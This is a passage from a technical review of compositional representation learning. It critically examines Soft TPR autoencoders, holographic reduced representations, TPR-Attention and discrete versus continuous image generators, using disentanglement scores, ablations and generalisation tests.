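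An error in a single number has a different effect. Suppose there are four perpendicular roles whose entries are all 0.5 or −0.5, and rounding to the codebook corrects any filler that is off by less than 1.

| Error in one number | Separate slots | Superposed code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | One filler off by 1.5, so one factor wrong | Four fillers off by 0.75, so none wrong |
| 3 | One filler off by 3, so one factor wrong | Four fillers off by 1.5, so all four wrong |

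Superposition thus protects against moderate errors in single numbers but does worse with large ones. Sun and colleagues report no experiment that adds noise to a code.

### Vectors close to a tensor product

If the fillers come from a finite list, the exact tensor products are isolated points in the space of all vectors. Sun and colleagues think an encoder has trouble learning to produce them. They also consider the exact form too strict for some real data. Their example is French liaison, the consonant sound that links some words to the next, which linguists have described as a weighted mixture of several fillers in one role.

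A Soft TPR is therefore any vector z that lies within a small distance ε of an exact tensor product ψ:

‖z − ψ‖ < ε

where the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one. Sun and colleagues use an example with the fillers red (1, 2, 3), blue (2, 2, 3) and square (0, 0, 1), and the roles shape (1, 0) and colour (1, 1). The exact code for a red square is (1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3). Now suppose an encoder outputs

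z = (1.4, 2.1, 3.9, 1.3, 2.0, 3.1)

which is 0.53 away from that code. Unbinding the colour means reading the last three numbers, (1.3, 2.0, 3.1). These are 0.32 away from red and 0.71 from blue, so the colour is red. Unbinding the shape means subtracting the last three numbers from the first three, which gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the nearest filler is the square. The exact codes for the red and the blue square are 1.41 apart, so with an ε above 0.71 some vectors would count as soft versions of both.

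Sun and colleagues don't fix a value for ε. Training penalises the distance and doesn't enforce a limit.

### From image to code and back

The Soft TPR Autoencoder adds a middle stage to an ordinary autoencoder. On the MPI3D photographs it works as follows.

1. **Encode.** A convolutional network turns the image into a vector z of 384 numbers, which is the Soft TPR. It is a grid of 32 filler dimensions by 12 role dimensions.
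2. **Unbind.** The model has ten role vectors, which it draws at random, makes perpendicular with length one, and never trains. Each role is then its own unbinding vector, and applying it to z gives a soft filler of 32 numbers.
3. **Round.** The model replaces each soft filler with the nearest of 50 learned codebook entries. All roles share the codebook, so the same entry could stand for magenta on the floor and magenta on the object.
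4. **Rebuild.** It binds the ten chosen entries to their roles and adds the results, which gives an exact tensor product ψ*.
5. **Decode.** A second convolutional network draws the image from ψ*.

The design is the same for the other datasets, but the sizes differ. On Shapes3D, the code has 512 numbers and the codebook has 57 entries. On Cars3D, the code has 1,536 numbers and the codebook has 106 entries. Cars3D has 199 car models, more than its codebook has entries, so no single role can represent them all. The model has ten roles for every dataset, although Cars3D has only three factors, Shapes3D six and MPI3D seven.

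Sun and colleagues call the choice of fillers greedy because the model picks each one without regard to the others. When the roles are perpendicular, this still finds the exact tensor product nearest to z. The squared distance from z to any exact tensor product is then the sum of ten separate distances, one for each role, plus a remainder that doesn't depend on the fillers, so choosing the nearest filler for each role minimises the total.

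### The loss and the image pairs

The training loss has five parts:

‖z − ψ*‖² + reconstruction error + codebook losses + λ₁ · swap error + λ₂ · pair loss

The first part is the form penalty, which keeps z close to an exact tensor product. The reconstruction error is the difference between the image and the decoder's output. The codebook losses are the two from the VQ-VAE, averaged over the ten roles.

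When the roles are perpendicular, the form penalty largely repeats the codebook losses. It equals the summed squared distances between the soft fillers and their codebook entries, plus the size of the part of z that no role covers. On MPI3D, that part is 64 of z's 384 numbers, because there are twelve role dimensions but only ten roles. Apart from those 64 numbers and a rotation, the model is a VQ-VAE that rounds ten separate vectors per image to codebook entries. The other two parts of the loss determine what the vectors represent.

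Both use pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor. Each pair is labelled with the factor that differs, for example floor colour, but not with its values. Sun and colleagues call this weak supervision and consider it necessary because Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled images alone aren't enough to identify the factors.

The swap error tests whether the role for floor colour holds only the floor colour. The model swaps the two images' fillers for that role, and the decoder should then draw the second image from the first image's altered code, and the first image from the second's. The result of a swap is always the other image in the pair, so this loss never trains the decoder on a new combination. The loss also has little influence, since its weight λ₁ is below 0.001 on Cars3D and Shapes3D and zero on MPI3D.

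The pair loss matters more. The model measures how far the rounded filler for each role moves between the two images, and turns the ten distances into probabilities. The loss is low if the role for the changed factor gets nearly all of the probability. If that role's filler moves by 2 and the other nine stay the same, the role's probability is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. If the filler moves by 5, the probability is 0.94 and the loss is 0.06. Training thus pushes the fillers for different floor colours apart, and keeps the other nine fillers still when only the floor changes.

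VCT uses a similar loss, but it swaps a random token and has no label for what the token means. In Soft TPR, the label always assigns floor colour to the same role. The FactorVAE and DCI scores are higher when each role encodes one factor, so this supervision trains the model quite directly towards a good score.

### Disentanglement scores

Sun and colleagues compare Soft TPR with seven models, averaging five runs of each. Five of the models learn from pairs of images and represent each factor with one number: SlowVAE, GVAE, ML-VAE, an image generator by Shu and colleagues, and Ada-GVAE-k, a version of Locatello and colleagues' model that also learns how many factors changed. The other two, VCT and COMET, represent each factor with a vector and learn without supervision. The table gives DCI disentanglement scores for most of the models.

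| Model | Supervision | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft TPR | Pairs, with the changed factor named | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.828 |
| Ada-GVAE-k | Pairs, with the number of changed factors | 0.664 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| SlowVAE | Pairs | 0.509 | 0.850 | 0.355 |
| GVAE | Pairs, with the changed factor named | 0.262 | 0.842 | 0.245 |
| VCT | None | 0.382 | 0.884 | 0.475 |
| COMET | None | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

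Soft TPR leads clearly on Cars3D and MPI3D and comes second on Shapes3D, where its gap to Ada-GVAE-k is smaller than the spread between runs. It also has the highest FactorVAE score on all three datasets, with 0.949 on MPI3D against 0.689 for VCT. It has the highest mutual information gap only on MPI3D.

The labels can't fully explain the lead, because GVAE had the same labels and scored only 0.245 on MPI3D. Extra parameters don't explain it either, since the codebook adds only 1,600 on MPI3D and enlarging the scalar models to match didn't improve their scores.

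Soft TPR's lead over VCT is smaller than reported. Sun and colleagues took VCT's score of 0.475 from its original publication, but VCT reached 0.611 when they trained it themselves to track its progress. Soft TPR scored 0.799 in the same set of results, a lead of 31% rather than the reported 74%. None of the seven rivals combines a vector for each factor with supervision by pairs, so the table can't separate the benefit of superposition from the benefit of combining vectors with labels.

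Soft TPR also needs about twenty times as many arithmetic operations per image as the scalar models, but only about a hundredth as many as VCT.

### Puzzles and few labels

The other results measure how well a second model can use the frozen codes. Sun and colleagues trained small Wild Relation Networks to solve the puzzles with a missing picture. They also tested a version of each competing model with its code expanded or compressed to roughly the size of Soft TPR's code, and the tables below compare Soft TPR with the best result from any version of any competing model. The first table shows results for different lengths of encoder training.

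| Training steps for the encoder | Soft TPR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.804 | 0.631 (Ada-GVAE-k, stretched) |
| 1,000 | 0.864 | 0.932 (VCT) |
| 10,000 | 0.952 | 0.904 (SlowVAE, stretched) |
| 100,000 | 0.884 | 0.949 (SlowVAE, stretched) |
| 200,000 | 0.869 | 0.984 (COMET) |

Soft TPR has a large lead after 100 steps, but an encoder has learned very little by then. Its output is still close to a random summary of the image, and a random summary with 512 numbers keeps more of the image than one with ten. Expanding a ten-number code afterwards can't restore what it lost. The comparison should have included a plain autoencoder with a 512-number code as a control. Width can't be the only cause of the lead, though, because VCT's code has 5,120 numbers and VCT reached only 0.440 after 100 steps.

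Once the scalar models' codes had been stretched, the fully trained Soft TPR was less accurate than all of them except Shu and colleagues' generator. Soft TPR's accuracy had fallen since step 10,000. One possible reason is that training keeps pulling z towards the codebook, which removes details that a solver could use.

Stretching the code had a surprisingly large effect. SlowVAE's accuracy after full training was 0.396 with its original ten numbers and 0.959 with the stretched code, which multiplies each number by a fixed random vector and so contains no new information. This is probably because Adam moves every weight by a similar amount at each step, so a solver with fifty weights for each factor can adapt faster than a solver with one. The gain from stretching is much larger than the gap between Soft TPR and its best rivals at any stage, so we can learn little about layout from this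 test unless the codes have the same width.

The second table uses fully trained encoders and varies the number of puzzles that the solver trained on. Guessing gives 0.167.

| Training puzzles | Soft TPR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.273 | 0.228 (VCT) |
| 500 | 0.360 | 0.287 (GVAE, stretched) |
| 1,000 | 0.412 | 0.326 (VCT) |
| 10,000 | 0.560 | 0.684 (GVAE, stretched) |
| 100,000 | 0.869 | 0.983 (COMET) |

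In the main text, Sun and colleagues give 0.277 as the next best result with 500 puzzles, because that table leaves out the stretched codes. With or without those codes, Soft TPR is ahead up to 1,000 puzzles and behind from 10,000. A solver with an accuracy of 0.36 fails most puzzles, so the early lead has limited practical value.

In the second task, a multilayer neural network predicts the continuous factors from the code. On MPI3D, Soft TPR's R² was 0.490 with 100 labelled images, against 0.206 for the best competing method, and 0.594 against 0.222 with 250 images. These are the clearest gains in the paper. SlowVAE scored higher than Soft TPR with 10,000 images (0.863 to 0.757) and with all the images (0.981 to 0.882). The advantage with few labels also depends on the dataset. On Shapes3D with 100 images, Soft TPR scored 0.464, while a stretched COMET code scored 0.751.

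COMET's results show that a model with a low disentanglement score can still do well on downstream tasks. Its DCI on Shapes3D is 0.002, yet its fully trained codes predicted the factors there perfectly and gave the best accuracy on the puzzles.

### Removing one feature at a time

Sun and colleagues also changed parts of their own model and measured the DCI score on MPI3D.

| Version | DCI |
|---|---|
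| Full model | 0.828 ± 0.015 |
| Roles no longer perpendicular | 0.756 ± 0.039 |
| Decoder receives z instead of ψ* | 0.718 ± 0.051 |
| One-hot roles, so the code is a concatenation | 0.704 ± 0.135 |
| Much heavier form penalty | 0.598 ± 0.093 |
| One-hot roles and heavier form penalty, or no supervision by pairs | 0.225 ± 0.034 |

The one-hot version is the paper's best test of layout, because it keeps the codebook, supervision and code width unchanged. Its mean score is 0.124 lower than the full model's, but the spread between its runs is larger than this difference. The concatenated version still scored well above VCT, so most of Soft TPR's lead over VCT on MPI3D remains when the factors have separate slots.

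Sun and colleagues find the drop "somewhat surprising", since a rotation turns one version into the other. They suggest that sparse codes may change which information individual neurons specialise in, and that future models should learn roles that aren't perpendicular. The paper's version without perpendicular roles doesn't settle whether this would help, because the paper doesn't report whether that version used proper unbinding vectors. If it used the roles themselves instead, each filler would have contained traces of the others.

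The heavier form penalty is meant to test whether an encoder needs freedom to deviate from the exact tensor product. It lowered the score by 0.230, a larger effect than the layout's. But raising one weight in a sum of losses also reduces the relative weight of the others, including the pair loss that trains each role to encode its factor, so the drop may come partly from weaker supervision.

The paper's main text attributes the lowest score, 0.225 ± 0.034, to the model with one-hot roles and a heavier penalty, but the appendix attributes it to the full model without pair supervision. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to give the same mean and spread, so one of these descriptions is probably wrong. If the appendix is right, Soft TPR without pair supervision separates the factors less well than VCT does, and the main text has no result for removing both features.

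### Continuous output, discrete bottleneck

Only the encoder's output in Soft TPR is continuous, although the representation is labelled "fully continuous". The decoder receives only sums of codebook entries. On MPI3D there are 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) possible sums, the same number as concatenating the entries would give. The disentanglement scores also come from the rounded fillers, so the high DCI scores measure a discrete code.

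Giving the decoder the continuous z instead of the full model's discrete input lowered DCI from 0.828 to 0.718, which is evidence that this rounding helps. This agrees with Hsu and colleagues' finding that rounding improves the separation of factors.

For later tasks, the result is reversed. Sun and colleagues gave the prediction network either the soft code z or the exact product ψ* from the same trained models. The table shows R² for the exact code, then the soft code.

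| Dataset | 100 labelled images | 250 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.361 → 0.638 | 0.537 → 0.832 |
| Shapes3D | 0.447 → 0.481 | 0.669 → 0.728 |
| MPI3D | 0.415 → 0.531 | 0.598 → 0.621 |

Both codes are superposed and have the same length, so this comparison isolates discreteness better than the comparisons with rival models. The soft code did better every time, although on Shapes3D, and on MPI3D with 250 images, the gain was smaller than the spread between runs. The task favours continuous codes, since the network has to predict factors such as rotation whose values lie on a scale. A soft filler between two entries can indicate an intermediate angle, and rounding discards that information.

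It is less clear that the soft code captures structure that doesn't fit roles and fillers, as in the liaison example. The decoder never receives the difference between z and ψ*, so that difference can't improve the reconstruction, and the form penalty pushes it towards zero. The three datasets also contain no such structure, because a list of factor values describes each image completely.

### New combinations

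Sun and colleagues do not test Soft TPR on image combinations absent from the encoder's training, either in the main text or in the appendices. They test the prediction network on a random sample of 1,000 images. They acknowledge that earlier studies found little evidence that compositional codes improve compositional generalisation, and cite Montero and colleagues' suggestion that the later processing must be compositional too.

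They propose doing this by recombining the fillers that the unbinding step recovers. For example, one could take the magenta from one image and the cylinder from another and build the code for a magenta cylinder, which no training image shows. Building the code would work by design, since every image uses the same codebook and roles, but it is unclear whether the decoder could draw the result. Montero and colleagues' decoder received the exact factor values and still couldn't draw a square on the right, and Soft TPR's decoder has no mechanism to prevent this kind of failure.

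One appendix experiment has a systematic split, but on language rather than images. Sun and colleagues replaced the image networks with simple recurrent ones, dropped the supervision by pairs, and tested the codes on bAbI, a set of short stories with questions. One version of the test differs systematically from the training data. The table gives the percentage of wrong words.

| Model | Ordinary test | Systematic test |
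|---|---|---|
| Exact tensor product | 4.54 | 6.51 |
| Soft TPR | 2.79 | 3.64 |
| Best earlier tensor-product network | 0.45 | 1.21 |

Error rose less on the systematic test with the soft code (0.85 points) than with the exact one (1.97 points). The earlier network made far fewer errors on both tests, and its error rose by 0.76 points, but it trained on the questions from start to finish, while Soft TPR learned its codes only by reconstructing the text. Sun and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

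### Attention over tensor products

Later work has tested tensor products on held-out combinations, though without learning the representations from images. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) introduces the kind of compositional processing that Soft TPR lacks, using a version of attention that looks items up by role and filler.

Each object is a tensor product with perpendicular roles, and the memory M is the sum of every object O bound to itself:

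M = Σ O ⊗ O

Suppose the memory holds a red circle and a blue square, and the query is for the shape of the red object. The operation compares each object's colour filler with red. If the vectors for red and blue are perpendicular unit vectors, the red circle gets a weight of 1 and the blue square a weight of 0, so the lookup returns the red circle. Unbinding its shape role gives "circle". A learned linear map can then transform this filler, and the operation binds the result to a new role.

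Binding each object to itself keeps its properties together, which a plain sum of two objects can't do, but it requires a larger memory. If the model stored M in full, an object represented by 384 numbers, as in Soft TPR's MPI3D code, would need a memory of 147,456 numbers.

The test uses Montero and colleagues' task, in which a model receives two objects and the name of a factor, and must produce the first object with that factor taken from the second. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz gave the model the true factor values from dSprites instead of images. They left large objects at positive horizontal positions out of training in one experiment, squares at positive horizontal positions in another, and red squares in a third, for which they added random colours to the data. They then placed the unfamiliar combination in the first object, in the second, or only in the required output.

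They compared one layer of their attention with one layer each of ordinary attention and a ResNet. All three could copy the first object and change only what was necessary. On the red squares, the tensor-product layer had the lowest loss in all three tests, averaged over five runs. It still had the lowest loss when the code included an extra part that mixed two factors, such as a random linear mixture of shape and colour.

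The task suits the new layer unusually well, because replacing one filler and keeping the others is almost exactly what unbinding and binding do. The result shows that a network with these operations built in can apply them to new combinations, but not that an ordinary network would learn them. The mixing is also milder than in images. Each linear mixture is added to a list that still contains the clean factors, whereas a picture shows a square's shape and position only through the pixels they jointly determine.

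Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz warn that the advantage might not persist with several layers. They plan to add a learned encoder that works from pixels, which they expect to be possible because earlier models have recovered separate factors from images. But those models did so mainly on familiar combinations. Their encoder would also have to give the right code to a square in a new place, and Montero and colleagues' encoders failed this test even when trained on the correct factor values.

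## Holographic representations with a learned codebook

Soft TPR learns from labelled pairs of images. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, built a similar autoencoder that uses neither labels nor pairs. It also binds fillers to roles and adds the results into one vector, but its binding operation doesn't make the vector longer.

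Velasquez Olivera and colleagues call their code symbolic, meaning that it consists of role-filler pairs whose fillers come from a finite list. Its values are therefore discrete, but its layout is superposed. Sun and colleagues use "symbolic" for codes that give each part its own slot.

### Binding by circular convolution

Plate introduced the holographic reduced representation (HRR) in a 1991 conference paper and gave the full theory in *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995). HRRs belong to the vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods that use long random vectors as symbols. Each role and each filler is a vector of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. When d is large, each vector has a length of about 1 and any two are nearly perpendicular.

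The tensor product of two such vectors is a grid of d × d numbers. Circular convolution adds up the numbers along the grid's diagonals, which leaves only d numbers. As Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, it projects the grid back to the original dimension. The formula is

(c ⊛ x)ⱼ = Σₖ cₖ xⱼ₋ₖ

where positions wrap around, so the place before the first is the last. The result is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the filler x, with the role c supplying the weights. If the role is (1, 2, 0) and the filler is (3, 0, 1), the result is the filler plus twice its copy shifted one place to the right:

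(3, 0, 1) + 2 · (1, 3, 0) = (5, 6, 1)

Unbinding keeps the role's first number in place, reverses the order of the others, and convolves the result with the code. Here the reversed role is (1, 0, 2), and the convolution gives (17, 8, 11). Dividing by the role's squared length, 5, gives (3.4, 1.6, 2.2), a poor copy of (3, 0, 1).

By Plate's calculation, the error in each number has a variance of about 1/d, as large as the variance of the filler's own numbers, so longer vectors don't make the numbers more accurate relative to their size. But the error points in a random direction, so a long noisy copy is still much closer to the right filler than to an unrelated one. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory, which stores every possible filler and replaces a noisy copy with the closest entry. The codebook does this in the 2026 model.

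Summing several pairs causes cross-talk, or interference between the pairs, which Smolensky called intrusion. With m pairs, the signal in each recovered number is 1/m as strong as the noise. Accuracy falls severely beyond about ten pairs, according to *Lempel-Ziv Networks* (2022).

Plate encoded the sentence "Mark ate the fish" in 512 numbers and used it as a filler in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", which also took 512 numbers. Tensor products with roles and fillers of that length would need 262,144 numbers for the first sentence and about 134 million for the second. HRRs are smaller but less accurate. When Plate asked who ate the fish in the first sentence, the answer had a similarity of 0.62 to "Mark" and 0.47 to "John", the next best match. In the nested sentence, the similarities were 0.27 to "Mark" and 0.23 to "Paul" when Plate did not clean up the inner sentence first.

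The saving matters little for images of a single object. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues use only one level of binding, so their experiments don't test the nesting that HRRs are good at.

### The autoencoder

The model processes an image in six steps.

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a vector z of 512 numbers.
2. The model unbinds z with nine role vectors, which Velasquez Olivera and colleagues call symbols. It draws them at random before training and never changes them. This gives nine noisy vectors of 512 numbers each.
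3. A small neural network, the denoising network, cleans up each of the nine vectors.
4. The model replaces each cleaned vector with the nearest of 512 learned codebook vectors. All nine slots share the codebook.
5. It binds the chosen vectors to their symbols again and adds the results.
6. A second convolutional network draws the image from this sum.

The training loss contains the reconstruction error, the two codebook losses from the VQ-VAE and three regularisers. Each regulariser pushes a set of vectors towards the statistics of random HRR vectors, using the formula

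(average squared length − target)² + (mean)² + (variance − target)²

The codebook vectors and the cleaned vectors have a target length of 1 and a target variance of 1/d. z should have squared length m and variance m/d, as a sum of m bound pairs would.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues set the weight of the regulariser on z to zero. Larger weights made z more like a true HRR but worsened disentanglement. Their pseudocode uses the same weight for the regulariser on the cleaned vectors, so apparently only the codebook regulariser was active. Sun and colleagues also got lower scores when they pushed their encoder harder towards an exact tensor product.

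Unbinding separates the factors less in the HRR model than in Soft TPR. Soft TPR's roles are perpendicular, so each soft filler depends on its own 32 dimensions of the code. In the HRR model, unbinding with a symbol multiplies each frequency component of z by a fixed number that is practically never zero, so the step is reversible. Each of the nine noisy vectors therefore contains all the information in z, arranged differently, and the denoising network and the rounding have to extract a different factor from each.

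Velasquez Olivera and colleagues argue that the HRR structure itself favours separation. They base this on a proof that the nine noisy vectors are nearly independent for a given image, with the remaining dependence shrinking in proportion to m²/d. But the proof treats the symbols as random, while a trained model has one fixed set, whose cross-talk isn't random. The proof also assumes some extra noise in every slot, since without it the nine vectors obey an exact linear relation and the bound fails. It describes the errors of unbinding but does little to explain which factor ends up in which slot.

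### How much the code can hold

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the information that the final sum ẑ can carry about the image x:

I(x; ẑ) ≤ min( m · (d/2) · log(1 + 1/m), m · log k )

Here m is the number of slots, d the length of the vectors and k the number of codebook entries. The first term treats each slot as a noisy channel. By Shannon's formula, each number sent carries at most ½ log(1 + signal/noise). The signal-to-noise ratio is 1/m, and each slot has d numbers. The second term applies because a choice among k entries carries at most log k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

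| | d = 256, m = 10, k = 64 | d = 512, m = 9, k = 512 (the experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from unbinding noise | 10 · 128 · ln 1.1 ≈ 122 nats | 9 · 256 · ln(10/9) ≈ 243 nats |
| Limit from the codebook | 10 · ln 64 ≈ 42 nats | 9 · ln 512 ≈ 56 nats |

The codebook is the tighter limit in both cases, and in the smaller example it would remain so until it had about 200,000 entries. Adding slots barely raises the total for the noisy channel because each slot also gets noisier. That total can never exceed d/2 nats.

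The noise can still cause errors well below this limit. Plate's approximate formula for random vectors gives about an 11% chance of at least one decoding error when nine pairs are summed in a vector of 512 numbers and there are 512 possible fillers. A trained model may do better, because its symbols are fixed and the networks can learn to compensate for them.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues argue that the limit helps to explain disentanglement, since a code can reach its capacity only if no two slots repeat the same information. But the code doesn't need to reach its capacity on these datasets. Numbering every image in Shapes3D takes about 13 nats, less than a quarter of the 56 available, so the model has plenty of room to store a factor twice or to mix factors. The formula is more useful for choosing the sizes of the vectors and the codebook.

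### Disentanglement scores

The experiments used the four datasets from the QLAE study: Shapes3D, Falcor3D, Isaac3D and the MPI3D photographs of more complex objects. All models used the same encoder and decoder design, though the HRR model had about 3% more parameters because of its longer code. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues tuned one setting of each competing model on each dataset, kept the HRR model's settings fixed, and ran everything five times. The table gives averages over the datasets.

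| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| QLAE | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| HRR model | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

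The HRR model had the best average on five of the six scores and tied with the VQ-VAE on explicitness. Its lead in modularity was small, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the best rival on every dataset. QLAE had higher modularity on MPI3D (0.56, against 0.51 for the HRR model), and the β-VAE scored about the same on Falcor3D (0.64, against 0.63). The HRR model's clearest gain was in DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, where it scored 0.88 ± 0.02 and QLAE scored 0.76 ± 0.08. The VQ-VAE reconstructed images more accurately on average than the HRR model on every dataset except MPI3D.

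QLAE's modularity of 0.65 is also well below the 0.76 that Hsu and colleagues reported on the same datasets with a different network and more latents. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues left out *Tripod*, QLAE's successor, because its original network took too much compute for them to train and its results were unstable on their network. They therefore don't claim that their model is the best available.

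The number of slots in these runs is uncertain. According to the main text, every model has 1.5 slots per factor, but the list of settings gives the HRR model nine slots in all experiments. These figures agree for Shapes3D, which has six factors, but not for Isaac3D, which has nine.

The researchers scored the list of chosen codebook entries, as Sun and colleagues did with Soft TPR and Hsu and colleagues did with the VQ-VAE. They didn't score the summed vector, so the HRR model's scores show that training produced a fairly well separated discrete code, but not that the summed vector is easier for another network to use.

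The comparison with the VQ-VAE, which also rounds to a codebook of vectors but doesn't add them up, comes closest to testing layout. The HRR model scored 0.11 higher on modularity and 0.05 higher on DCI disentanglement. The two models also differ in other ways, such as the denoising network, so we can't attribute the higher scores to superposition alone.

### Rounding and robustness to noise

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues then added random noise to each model's code and measured how well the decoder could still reconstruct the image. The noise ranged from 0.01 to 100 times the signal's power. The HRR model and the VQ-VAE did far better than the β-VAE, β-TCVAE and QLAE. On most datasets, the HRR model did slightly better than the VQ-VAE.

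The VQ-VAE is about as robust even though it doesn't add its vectors together, so rounding is the likelier cause. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also explain the result this way, and note that training can spread the codebook entries far apart.

QLAE also rounds, but its codebooks contain single numbers. When the noise is as strong as the signal, it has a standard deviation of 0.32, while QLAE's ten values are initially only 0.11 apart, so rounding usually picks the wrong value. Two random vectors of 512 numbers and length 1 are about 1.41 apart, and equally strong noise typically moves one only 0.04 towards the other. If nine such vectors are added together, noise as strong as their sum typically moves a vector about 0.13 towards another. This simplified calculation suggests that robustness comes from rounding to vectors of many numbers, and that adding more vectors into the same 512 numbers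 reduces it.

No published ablation settles the matter. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues list five changes that either didn't help or made the model worse:

- drawing the symbols with an improved method from Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*
- freezing the codebook
- training the symbols
- removing the denoising network
- learning the codebook vectors directly, without the small network that generates them

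None of these removes the rounding or the binding. One useful control would keep the summed code but skip the rounding. Another would keep the rounding but concatenate the nine vectors, with the same total length. Trainable symbols did not help, although Sun and colleagues had suggested learning the roles as a way to improve Soft TPR.

### Image pairs and new combinations

Earlier researchers mostly designed their vector symbolic codes for images by hand, for example by adding up one vector for each pixel's position and brightness. Such codes can contain only the structure that the designer thought of. Researchers who trained networks to produce the codes usually relied on labels.

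Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024), in *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, came closest to the 2026 model. Their network uses attention to take a weighted blend of frozen value vectors, whereas the 2026 model makes a single choice from its codebook. Their network trains on pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, which are easy to make from a dataset that contains every combination of factors but hard to find among ordinary photographs. The 2026 model's main practical advance is therefore that it trains on single images without labels.

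In the older study, Korchemnyi and colleagues went further on new combinations. They left out of training any images with squares in the right half, a combination much like the one on which Montero and colleagues' models failed. They present the outcome as example images, so there is no error rate to compare with the earlier failures.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues trained on every image in each dataset and calculated the scores on a sample of the same images. They also swapped single slots from one image's code into another's and decoded the result. These swaps mostly changed one factor at a time, while swaps in QLAE sometimes also changed an object's orientation. But the decoder had trained on every combination of factor values, so even a perfect swap would only have reproduced a training image. They leave compositional generalisation to future work.

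## Image generators with discrete or continuous outputs

The studies that credit rounding with better disentanglement, such as those of QLAE and the HRR model, trained their models on every combination of factors. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) tested discreteness on combinations missing from training. It used image generators, which draw an image from a description such as "blonde, male, not smiling". Generators that learned to choose from a finite list did much worse on new combinations than those that learned to predict continuous values.

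### Four generators

These generators use a tokeniser, an autoencoder trained beforehand that turns each image into a grid of vectors called tokens. The generator learns to produce such grids from a description, called the conditioning, and the tokeniser's decoder turns them into images.

Farid and colleagues compared four generators that form a chain from discrete to continuous outputs. MaskGIT, at the discrete end, uses a VQ-VAE as its tokeniser. In training, it hides part of the grid and predicts the codebook entry at each hidden position. To generate an image, it starts with every position hidden and fills in its most confident predictions first.

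GIVT also fills in hidden positions, but it predicts a vector instead of an entry number. For each position it outputs a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves that shows where the vector probably lies. MAR also hides positions, but fills each one in by diffusion. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been mixed into its training vectors. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a clean vector remains. DiT, the Diffusion Transformer, applies diffusion to the whole grid at once, without hiding any positions.

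| Model | Hides positions | Training loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | Yes | Probability of the correct codebook entry | Discrete |
| GIVT | Yes | Probability density at the correct vector | Continuous |
| MAR | Yes | Diffusion, separately for each position | Continuous |
| DiT | No | Diffusion, for the whole grid | Continuous |

Unlike MaskGIT's loss, GIVT's loss depends on how far a prediction is from the correct value. If MaskGIT gives the correct entry, a red, a probability of 0.2, its loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whether the other 0.8 goes to a slightly darker red or to blue. If the correct value for GIVT is 1 and the model predicts a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, centring the curve on 0.9 instead of 1 adds 0.02 to the loss, while centring it on 0 adds 2.

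### The test with three binary factors

The test comes from an earlier study, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which covered only diffusion models. The models generated images of a single circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. Training included only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Three of the others, such as large blue triangles, are one change away from the nearest training combination, and small blue triangles are two changes away.

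The diffusion model eventually drew all eight. It learned the training combinations first, produced blue objects one change away at around epoch 20, and drew small blue triangles at around epoch 40. The last ability appeared suddenly, and Okawa and colleagues explain this by multiplication. If a model has a chance p of learning each of n skills at every step, the chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is

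P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the chance of having learned one skill is 65% after 10 steps and 96% after 30. The chance of having learned three skills rises from 28% to 88% over the same interval, so it starts later and climbs faster.

This success depended on which four combinations the model trained on. When Okawa and colleagues replaced the small red circles with small blue triangles, every small object in the training data was a triangle, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on one of the missing combinations didn't fix this.

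Farid and colleagues used the same design for all four generators. In their experiment with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the factors are gender, hair colour (black or blonde) and smile. In their example, a generator trains on non-smiling blonde women and smiling black-haired men, and must then generate a non-smiling blonde man.

To score the images of shapes, Farid and colleagues trained a probe, or small classifier, for each factor. An image counts as correct only if all the probes recognise the requested values. The researchers trained the probes on all eight combinations, including those held out from the generators, which makes the scoring fairer because a probe that had seen only red triangles might mistake a blue triangle for a circle. But a probe for a binary factor must choose one of two answers, so even a meaningless image could pass. The researchers found that the probes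 were usually confident about the images they accepted, and that the probes' accuracy fell when the researchers blurred real images or shuffled their parts.

### Categories against continuous values

The next table shows the percentage of images in which every factor is correct. The causal models produce tokens one at a time in a fixed order. The averages for MaskGIT on Shapes3D combine the paper's separate figures for each group of combinations.

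| Dataset and model | Training combinations | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes2D, DiT | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Shapes2D, MaskGIT | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
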